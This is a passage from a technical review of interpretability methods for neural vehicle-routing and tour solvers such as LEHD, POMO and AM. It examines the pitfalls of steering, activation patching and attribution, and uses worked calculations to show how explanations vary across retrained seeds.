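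Steering also does not show whether LEHD needs this information in ordinary use. To test that, the evaluator could erase the probe directions from every candidate's vector and count how many choices change. The evaluator could also patch only the path from b₂'s vector to b₁'s, leaving the paths to other candidates unpatched, to test whether the information travels as it would under the planning account.

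### Unnatural activations and misleading subspaces

A push can put the network into a state that no real instance would produce, and the response may then say little about its normal computation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this happens across a wide range of intervention methods, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. Askari and colleagues checked how much their pushes changed the vectors:

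| Strength α | Length after / before | Cosine with the original | Size of the push relative to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.987 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 0.968 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 0.896 | 0.50 |

At strength 5, the vector turns by only about 15 degrees, but these measures compare the push with the whole vector, not with how much activations naturally vary in that direction. Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than 20 of the 128 dimensions in LEHD's last layer carry large activations, often in the tens. If 16 dimensions have values around 20 and the other 112 have values around 1, the vector's length is about 81, and a push of 25% has a length of about 20. Spread evenly over the 112 small dimensions, that push changes each by about 1.9, nearly twice its usual size, yet the cosine is still 0.97. A more informative check would compare the steered point's probe score with the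 scores of points that LEHD visits two steps later.

Even a patch made from natural activations can leave the natural range if it replaces only part of a vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how such a patch can appear to find the part of the network that represents a property when it has found nothing of the kind. A toy vector with two numbers shows how:

- h₁ is 1 for an early deadline and −1 for a late one, but no later layer reads it.
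- h₂ is 0 on every real instance, but a later layer would respond to it.

The target has a late deadline, so its vector is (−1, 0), and the source has an early one, so its vector is (1, 0). The evaluator patches only the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which separates early from late deadlines. The source exceeds the target by 2/√2 = √2 along v, so the patched vector is

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

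The patch sets h₂ to 1 and changes the output, so v appears to hold the deadline that the policy uses, even though the policy ignores h₁ and h₂ never varies without patching. Patching the whole vector exposes the illusion, because (1, 0) has no effect on the output. A subspace patch is therefore suspect if it changes the output when the full patch does not.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice, and Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues dispute that it is common. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the question testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, and switching them off shows which interventions depended on them. In a task where the models chose between "he" and "she", two common measures of distance from natural activations were used to detect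 which successful interventions worked through a planted pathway. Their AUCs were 0.21 to 0.46, which is below chance, so the misleading interventions tended to stay closer to natural activations than the sound ones. Neither measure's AUC exceeded 0.62 on any task.

Their alternative records the range of each unit after the intervention point in natural runs that end in the same output, then repeats the intervention with each of these units confined to its range. The score is the resulting drop in the margin divided by a typical natural margin. If confinement reduces the margin from 3 to 0.5 and a typical natural margin is 4, the score is (3 − 0.5)/4 ≈ 0.63. The best version for each kind of pathway reached AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed single units outside their ranges. The score was unreliable when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

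In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on single units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one test of singular and plural verbs, using a method that searches for a subspace where intervening succeeds after the researchers have excluded the most likely ones. Searching for whatever changes the output is riskier than using a direction chosen for another reason. Askari and colleagues took their directions from probes trained to predict later moves, which lowers the risk, but repeating their steering with LEHD's later units kept within their natural ranges would test whether it depends on out-of-range units.

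### Patching the start of the tour

Askari and colleagues also changed the first point's embedding, which the decoder receives at every step. They first replaced it with the average embedding over many points, and did the same for the current point. The probability LEHD gave its original choice fell much more when they replaced the current point's embedding than when they replaced the first point's. LEHD's encoder has a single layer, so the average embedding probably resembles that of a point near the middle of the map. This test may show what happens when the vehicle seems to be somewhere else, rather than when its position is unknown.

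They then replaced the first point's embedding with that of another point already visited, the donor, and let the policy finish the tour. They measured the new tour's overlap with the original by finding the longest common subsequence, the longest list of points that appear in the same order in both tours, and dividing its length by the number of points left to visit. If the original order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the new one is 5, 3, 4, 2, 1, the longest common subsequence has two points (3, 4), so the overlap is 0.4. If the original order is reversed, it has four points (5, 3, 2, 1), so the overlap is 0.8.

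The angle in the table is the one between the old first point and the donor, seen from the current point.

| Angle | LEHD, same order | POMO, same order | LEHD, reversed | POMO, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 0.769 | 0.963 | 0.147 | 0.030 |
| 60–90° | 0.612 | 0.965 | 0.302 | 0.036 |
| 120–150° | 0.428 | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.042 |
| 150–180° | 0.391 | 0.963 | 0.544 | 0.052 |

Two random orders of 50 points would have an overlap of about 0.22, so even LEHD's lowest overlap reflects some shared order. When the tour has to end on the opposite side, LEHD tends to visit the remaining points in the opposite direction, as a good solver should, while POMO's order hardly changes.

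This patch avoids unnatural activations. LEHD's decoder drops all visited points except the first and the current one, so after the patch it receives exactly what it would if the tour had begun at the donor. The patch therefore works like a change to the problem. It shows that LEHD uses information about where the tour must end, but not which layers use it. For POMO, the patch shows that the first point's embedding has little influence, but POMO could still infer roughly where to finish from the remaining points.

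Askari and colleagues conclude that direction matters more than distance, because donors in a similar direction but at a different distance lowered LEHD's probability for its original choice the least. However, their donors do not cleanly separate the two factors. If the first point is at distance r from the current point, a donor directly opposite at the same distance lies 2r from the first point, while a donor in the same direction at distance 1.3r lies only 0.3r from it. Changing direction may therefore have had the larger effect because it moved the point further. A fairer comparison would use a donor at 60° to the original direction and distance r, and one in the same direction at distance 2r, since both lie r from the first point.

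A light decoder alone doesn't explain why POMO is so insensitive. AM also has a heavy encoder and a light decoder, yet its overlap in the same order between steps 20 and 45 falls from 0.626 at small angles to 0.380 at large ones.

In vehicle routing with 500 customers, where the donor replaces the depot, the contrast disappears:

| Angle | LEHD, same order | POMO, same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 0.496 | 0.168 |
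| 60–90° | 0.221 | 0.080 |
| 150–180° | 0.115 | 0.151 |

POMO's overlap is now low at every angle. Askari and colleagues note that the patch often sends a vehicle to an entirely different group of customers, which lowers the overlap for both networks. In an ordinary run, a customer's embedding is also never used in place of the depot's, so this patch is less natural than the one for tours. POMO also performs poorly at this size, with a gap of 40%, compared with 3.3% for LEHD. The finding that POMO ignores its starting point holds for tours of 100 points, and evaluators should not extend it to vehicle routing.

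### Pushing along directions that match a concept

In his July study, Afifi also pushed each encoder's activations along directions that correlate with a constraint family or with a concept such as capacity pressure. He then checked whether the matching concept moved as predicted. He reports a success rate of 1.00 for concepts in all six policies, and 0.48 to 0.59 for individual directions. He concludes from the perfect score that the matches "carry causal weight".

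The study gives no chance level and no results for random directions. If success means that the concept moves up rather than down as predicted, the chance level is 0.5, and the success rate for directions is close to that. With 32 directions, for example, a success rate of at least 0.59 would occur by chance about 19% of the time.

Chance could also produce the perfect score for concepts. Afifi does not say how he calculates it, but a concept may count as a success if at least one of its directions works. With five directions per concept and a 50% chance for each, at least one would work 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97% of the time. Repeating the test with random directions would show how much of the 1.00 score is due to chance.

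The test may also leave out the policy's decisions. Pushing the activations cannot change whether an instance has time windows, so any measured change must be in some readout of the activations. If the readout is linear, w · h + b, then a push of α along v changes it by α · w · v, regardless of what the decoder does with h. To learn whether a direction affects routing, the evaluator has to run the decoder on the pushed activations. Pushing towards greater capacity pressure, for instance, might make the vehicle return to the depot earlier.

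### The choice of metric

The same intervention can look large or small depending on how the evaluator measures it. Askari and colleagues report the drop in the probability of the original choice for their ablations and patches, and the change in the logit difference for steering. Suppose an intervention lowers the margin by 2 and only two candidates matter:

| Margin before | Probability before | Probability after | Drop |
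|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 46 points |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 22 points |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.6 points |

A network that is usually certain will seem insensitive to interventions if the evaluator looks only at probabilities. Logit differences avoid this problem within one network, but they are hard to compare between POMO, whose logits stay between −10 and 10, and LEHD, whose logits have no such limit. Dividing each effect by the network's typical logit margin makes the comparison fairer.

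Optimality gaps show whether an intervention harms the solution, but they could miss a complete reversal of the route because a tour and its reverse have the same length. Order overlap detects the reversal but doesn't show whether it harms the solution.

An intervention can also change more than the evaluator intended. In *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning* (2026), a study of how a transformer selects a solution method, patching the activations thought to encode the method changed the behaviour to the intended one in 73.8% of cases and preserved the answer in 96.7%. The controls included patches from a random source and from a source with the same method. An equivalent test for a routing policy would count how often the intervention leads to the predicted customer, how often it leads to a different one, and how often it changes steps it should leave alone.

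### The claim to the first causal account

Zhang and colleagues zeroed dimensions of LEHD and measured the effect on its tours almost a year before the work of Askari and colleagues, and Afifi pushed along latent directions two months before it. Askari and colleagues overlook these experiments when they call earlier studies "exclusively correlational" and describe their own work as, to the best of their knowledge, the first causal account of how neural routing solvers make decisions.

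Among the main studies of learned solvers, only Askari and colleagues change a specific representation inside the network and compare the effect on a specific choice with matched controls. Zhang and colleagues performed their ablations next to the output and measured only tour length. Afifi reports how concepts moved, but not which customers the policy chose.

They acknowledge precedents for their approach in work on game-playing networks. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) combined probes with patching on the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They found that its network represents the best move several turns ahead, and that its output depends on this representation in some positions. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead from its internal representations, and changed its behaviour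 by editing those representations.

### Testing a whole rule with causal abstraction

A single intervention shows that a component matters, but showing that a network computes a certain rule requires a set of interventions that follow the rule's steps. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the theory for such tests. The evaluator writes the rule as a small program, matches each of its intermediate quantities to a part of the activations, and patches that part from one run into another. The network passes if its choices change as the program's would under the same swap.

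Take the rule "go to the customer with the least slack", where slack is the time between the vehicle's arrival and the customer's deadline. In the target instance, P has 40 minutes of slack and Q has 20, so the rule chooses Q. The evaluator patches in the activations thought to hold P's slack from other instances:

| P's slack in the source | Choice the rule predicts |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | P |
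| 30 minutes | Q |

The score is the share of patches after which the policy makes the predicted choice. Patches predicted to change the choice need a separate score, because a patch that does nothing matches every prediction of no change. None of the four main studies of learned solvers tests a complete rule this way.

The method's weak point is how it matches the program's quantities to the activations. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that the method can align any network with any algorithm if the matching functions are flexible enough. For example, a network that computes squared distances will pass as one that computes distances if the matching function can take square roots. A more flexible function can compute more of the rule itself, and the score then reflects the function instead of the network.

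The evaluator can guard against this by choosing a simple form for the match in advance, such as a linear map, and scoring it on instances not used to fit it. The evaluator can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the policy. If the rule fits that copy equally well, the fit comes from the match rather than from anything the policy learned.

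## Repeating the tests on retrained networks

An explanation can pass every test on one trained network and still be wrong about a copy retrained from another seed, which matters to anyone who judges a design or regularly retrains a solver. Repeating the tests on several copies can answer three different questions:

- Does the explanation method give the same result twice on one network?
- Do retrained networks get the same explanation?
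- Do retrained networks compute the same thing?

Some explanation methods give different scores when rerun on the same network. A plain gradient gives the same scores every time, but a search that tries random edits and a probe trained from random weights do not. This variation limits how closely explanations of different copies can agree. If two runs of a method on one network name the same top customer at 80% of steps, 78% agreement between copies is not evidence that the copies differ.

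The other two questions can have different answers. All copies may get the same explanation because their inputs are measured in the same units, as when the gradient is largest for the feature with the smallest values. If two copies choose customers for different reasons, faithful explanations of them must differ.

### Same behaviour, different attributions

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate one optimal policy for a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, to compare the networks and found that 82 behaved identically. The gradient rankings of the ten input features still varied. Some networks ranked fuel second and the taxi's horizontal position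 third, while others reversed the two.

The printed rankings, which are those shared by at least two networks, differ only moderately. The feature "done" comes first in all of them. If it marks the end of a run, as its name suggests, it has the same value whenever the taxi still has a choice to make, so it cannot explain why the taxi made one choice over another.

Networks that behave identically on reachable states can still compute different functions. When Gross and colleagues raised the number of jobs to seven, five networks with different rankings completed them with probabilities of 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. Their differing attributions may therefore all have been faithful. The experiment does not show that the rankings predict which networks fail, because it has no comparison group with identical rankings.

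### Comparing copies on the same steps

For routing policies, the comparison could work like this:

1. Train several copies with different seeds. Check that their optimality gaps are similar and that their weights differ.
2. Let one copy build solutions, and record the partial solution at every step. Repeat this with each of the others, because a copy may be at its best in the states it reaches itself.
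3. Give every recorded partial solution to all copies, and explain each copy's next choice.
4. Separate the steps where two copies choose the same customer from those where they choose differently.
5. For each pair of copies and each group of steps, compare the agreement with the level expected by chance.

Unless the copies are tested on the same partial solutions, one copy's vehicle may be near the depot at step 20 while another's is across the map. Their explanations would then differ because the situations differ.

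The split in the fourth step has a precedent in image classification. An algorithm in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares the explanations of retrained models, and separates images that both models classify correctly from those that only one gets right. In routing, the split matters because the top-ranked customer is often likely to be the chosen one. Suppose two copies make the same choice at 70% of steps, and their attributions have the same top customer at 80% of those steps and 5% of the others. The overall agreement is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 58%, and most of the disagreement comes from the different choices. Excluding the chosen customer from the ranking, as in the deletion test, also helps reduce this effect. Where one copy chooses P and the other Q, the evaluator can still compare explanations of the same quantity by attributing the margin of P over Q in both.

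The result also applies only to the attribution method tested. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical image classifiers, argues that testing a single method is not enough to claim that explanations are stable in general.

### Agreement between four seeds

In his July study, Afifi computed gradient attributions on four copies of each of his six policies and averaged the agreement over the six possible pairs of copies. For the top three nodes, he measured agreement as the number of nodes in both copies' sets divided by the number in either.

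| Encoder and decoder | Top node | Top three nodes | Best alternative | Dominant family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, hard mask | 0.504 | 0.514 | 0.509 | 0.985 |
| Attention, recourse | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.508 | 0.948 |
| UniMP, hard mask | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.506 | 0.808 |
| UniMP, recourse | 0.520 | 0.518 | 0.515 | 0.627 |
| MoE, hard mask | 0.509 | 0.521 | 0.509 | 0.894 |
| MoE, recourse | 0.504 | 0.516 | 0.505 | 0.631 |

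He explains the node figures by near-ties. Many nodes have similar scores and the margins are small, so the exact order depends on the seed, while the dominant family mostly does not. But a small margin does not imply that the nodes' attribution scores are close.

The node figures are also strangely uniform. Three different measures give almost the same value for six policies, and Afifi reports a similar level for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Simple calculations show which patterns could produce this:

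| Assumed pattern | Top node | Top three nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Five nodes tie, in random order | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Two nodes tie, and the third is random | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Half of the comparisons match exactly, half are random among 51 nodes | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Afifi's average | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Ties among many nodes would give much lower agreement on the top node. Ties between exactly two nodes would fit the observed agreement, but they would have to occur in all six policies and under all three attribution methods. A separate two-way tie would also have to account for the best alternative.

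A mixture of exact matches and chance agreement fits more of the table. If half of the comparisons match exactly and the other half agree on the family at the chance rate for four equally common families, overall agreement on the family is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. The two graph encoders with recourse decoders have family agreement of 0.627 and 0.631.

Forced moves could supply some exact matches, but they make up only 14 to 26% of steps. Half of the pairs would match exactly if three of the four checkpoints held the same weights, because three of the six pairs would then compare a network with itself. The paper gives no evidence that this happened, but comparing the checkpoint files would show whether it did. Random agreement in the other half would be unsurprising if each network had built its own routes, and Afifi does not say whether the networks saw the same partial solutions. Reporting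 each pair separately would distinguish duplicate checkpoints, which would produce some pairs near 1 and others near 0, from ties, which would produce six pairs near 0.5.

The six pairs are also not independent observations. Each network appears in three of them, so one unusual network can lower half of the results.

### Correcting the family figures for chance

Agreement on the dominant family looks much better, but it needs the same correction for chance as agreement between attribution methods. Afifi doesn't report how often each copy names each family. Suppose every copy of the attention policy with a hard mask names capacity at 95% of steps and time windows at 5%. Chance agreement is then

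0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905,

and the observed 0.985 gives a kappa of (0.985 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.84. If the shares are 99% and 1%, chance agreement is 0.980 and kappa drops to 0.24.

If UniMP with the recourse decoder had four equally common families, chance agreement would be 0.25 and kappa would be (0.627 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.50. The policy with the lowest raw agreement could therefore have a higher kappa than the one with the highest. Afifi concludes that recourse decoders make the one-line family summary less stable, because their decisions depend on many features of the decoder's state. That may be right, but the raw agreement rates are not enough to establish it.

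Kappa does not remove agreement that comes from the design. Input units and the number of features in each family are the same in every copy, and both affect which family dominates. An evaluator can check this by computing the dominant family on untrained copies. If capacity also dominates at 95% of steps in those copies, training contributed little to the agreement.

### Matching activations between copies

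Comparing what two copies compute means comparing their activations, but the dimensions can't be matched by number. If the 128 dimensions of a network's embeddings are renumbered and the weights that read and write them are reordered to match, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. Random initialisation makes no numbering more likely than another, so the role that dimension 31 plays in one copy of LEHD may be played by dimension 5 or 112 in another.

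LEHD allows even more freedom. Since it has no normalisation between its layers, the whole embedding space can rotate without any effect on the logits, provided that the weights rotate with it. A quantity that lies along one axis in one copy could be spread over many axes in another. (AM and POMO normalise each dimension separately, which rules out most rotations but still allows renumbering.)

The claim that can carry over from Zhang and colleagues' ablations to retrained networks is that a few dimensions are nearly enough for good tours. To test it, the evaluator has to find the important dimensions in each retrained network separately and repeat the ablations on them.

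Other comparisons don't depend on the axes at all. The evaluator runs two copies on the same partial solutions and puts their activations into tables X and Y, where row i of both tables is the same customer at the same step. One option is to fit a linear map from X to Y on some instances and measure R² on others. Another is linear CKA, a similarity measure that Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. With each column centred on zero,

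CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Rotating or renumbering the columns of either table leaves the result unchanged, and identical spaces score 1.

Dimensions with large activations dominate CKA, which could be a problem for LEHD because only a few of its dimensions have large activations. If two dimensions have a standard deviation of 20 and a hundred others have a standard deviation of 1, the score depends almost entirely on the first two. Rescaling all the dimensions to the same standard deviation and recalculating CKA shows how much the rest agree. Two copies also look similar because both store the customers' coordinates, so the evaluator needs the score between a trained and an untrained copy as a baseline. Another check is to compare one network with a version of itself whose dimensions have been renumbered, which should give a perfect score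 under any sound method.

### What seeds do to sparse autoencoders

The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its own random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same language model. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

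Researchers count the features two autoencoders share by comparing the features' directions instead of their index numbers. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) computes the cosine similarity between every feature of one autoencoder and every feature of the other. An assignment algorithm then finds the best one-to-one pairing, and each pair with a similarity above 0.7 counts as a match.

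In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. All runs used the same data in the same order, so these differences come from the initial weights alone. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those are active less often.

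The unstable features rarely reappear individually, but together they span much the same subspace in every run, so they are not pure noise. For example, a direction midway between three perpendicular features has a cosine of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with each, so it counts as new under the 0.7 rule even though it lies within the space they span. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 features in a plane and 80 in the full space. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

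Subspace overlap should also be compared with the level expected by chance. The unstable features have an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any evenly spread variation.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features still scored well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Retraining the autoencoder can therefore expose features that only look meaningful. Nobody has yet run this test on the features for convex hulls and clusters that Narad and colleagues found in a routing solver.

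These autoencoders all use activations from the same network, so their directions share a coordinate system. Two retrained solvers have different coordinate systems, so comparing their directions by cosine similarity would make nearly every feature in one seem to be missing from the other. The evaluator can instead match features that are active on the same customers, or first fit a map between the two activation spaces.

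### Several explanations of one network

Even a perfect match between spaces would not guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several circuits (subsets of a network's components) could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed tests of causal alignment with the same network, and one algorithm aligned with different subspaces.

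*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that evidence from circuits also changes when researchers make different but equally defensible choices in the analysis. The circuits it found were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of one mechanism.

If the evaluator finds different circuits in two copies, the copies may still work alike, because the search could have found either circuit in either copy. Repeating the search several times on one copy shows how much its results vary without retraining.

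A more direct test is to swap explanations between the copies. For attributions, at steps where both copies make the same choice, the evaluator deletes customers from the second copy's input according to the first copy's ranking. If this changes the second copy's choices as often as deleting customers by its own ranking does, the two rankings are equally good for this purpose, even if they name different customers.

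### Clockwise or anti-clockwise

One published claim about routing solvers shows why retraining matters. Askari and colleagues tracked the angle between the tour's first edge and the line from the starting point to the current point, averaged over many instances. POMO tended to move clockwise around the starting point and AM anti-clockwise. They describe this as part of each model's learned strategy.

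The choice of direction is almost certainly an accident of the training run. Swapping the two coordinates of every point reflects an instance along the diagonal, which keeps tour lengths the same but turns a clockwise tour into an anti-clockwise one. In uniformly scattered data, the reflected instances are just as likely as the originals. Swapping the weights applied to the two coordinates in a trained network gives a new network that treats each reflected instance exactly as the old one treated the original, so it is equally good and sweeps the other way. Random initial weights are equally likely to lead to either network. Unless something in the training code favours a direction, half of all POMO and AM copies should therefore sweep clockwise and half anti-clockwise, for each method.

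With one network of each design, opposite directions would therefore appear half the time by chance. Askari and colleagues used the released checkpoints and do not report repeating the training with other seeds. They also retrained the models on clustered instances and found that the sweeps persisted. Their AM for vehicle routing turns mildly clockwise, in the opposite direction to their AM for tours, which fits the idea that direction is arbitrary.

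Retraining can test whether copies of a design sweep in either direction. The evaluator should measure how strongly each copy turns, regardless of direction, before averaging, because five clockwise and five anti-clockwise copies would otherwise average to no sweep. If six copies all turned the same way, it would be worth looking for an asymmetry in the data or the code, since the chance of this is only 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3% if both directions are equally likely.

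A reflected instance is also useful without retraining. A policy that follows the layout of the points will reverse direction on the mirror image, while one with a built-in clockwise sweep will go clockwise on both instances.

### Relabelling, rotating and reflecting

Other changes that leave the problem the same can test an explanation in a similar way. The simplest is to shuffle the customers in the input file. AM, POMO and LEHD compute the same embedding for each customer whatever the input order, so each customer's attribution should stay the same apart from rounding. If it doesn't, there is probably a bug, or the software breaks ties by input position. For POMO and LEHD, the evaluator also has to keep the same physical starting point, since the software may start from whichever point is first in the file.

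Rotating an instance leaves the best tour unchanged but alters the coordinates that the network receives. Askari and colleagues rotated each instance to six angles and recorded the difference between its largest and smallest optimality gaps. For instances with 100 uniformly scattered points, the average difference was 1.03 percentage points for LEHD, 1.71 for POMO and 4.84 for AM. These policies therefore depend on the orientation of the map.

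Some of that sensitivity may come from unfamiliar inputs. A 60° rotation about the centre moves the square's corners up to 0.18 outside its original boundary, where the training data had no points, and Askari and colleagues do not mention rescaling the points. Quarter turns and reflections keep every point inside the square.

Attribution scores can change under rotation even if the policy does not. Suppose the gradient for a customer's position is (1, 0). Adding the absolute values of its components gives a score of 1. After a 45° rotation, the gradient is (0.71, 0.71) and the score is 1.41, which could move this customer up the ranking. Using the length of the gradient, √(gₓ² + g_y²), avoids the problem.

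These checks also provide a baseline for disagreement between seeds. Suppose a policy chooses the same customer on an instance and its mirror image, but the customer with the highest attribution differs at 40% of those steps. A similar rate of disagreement between retrained copies then need not come from retraining.
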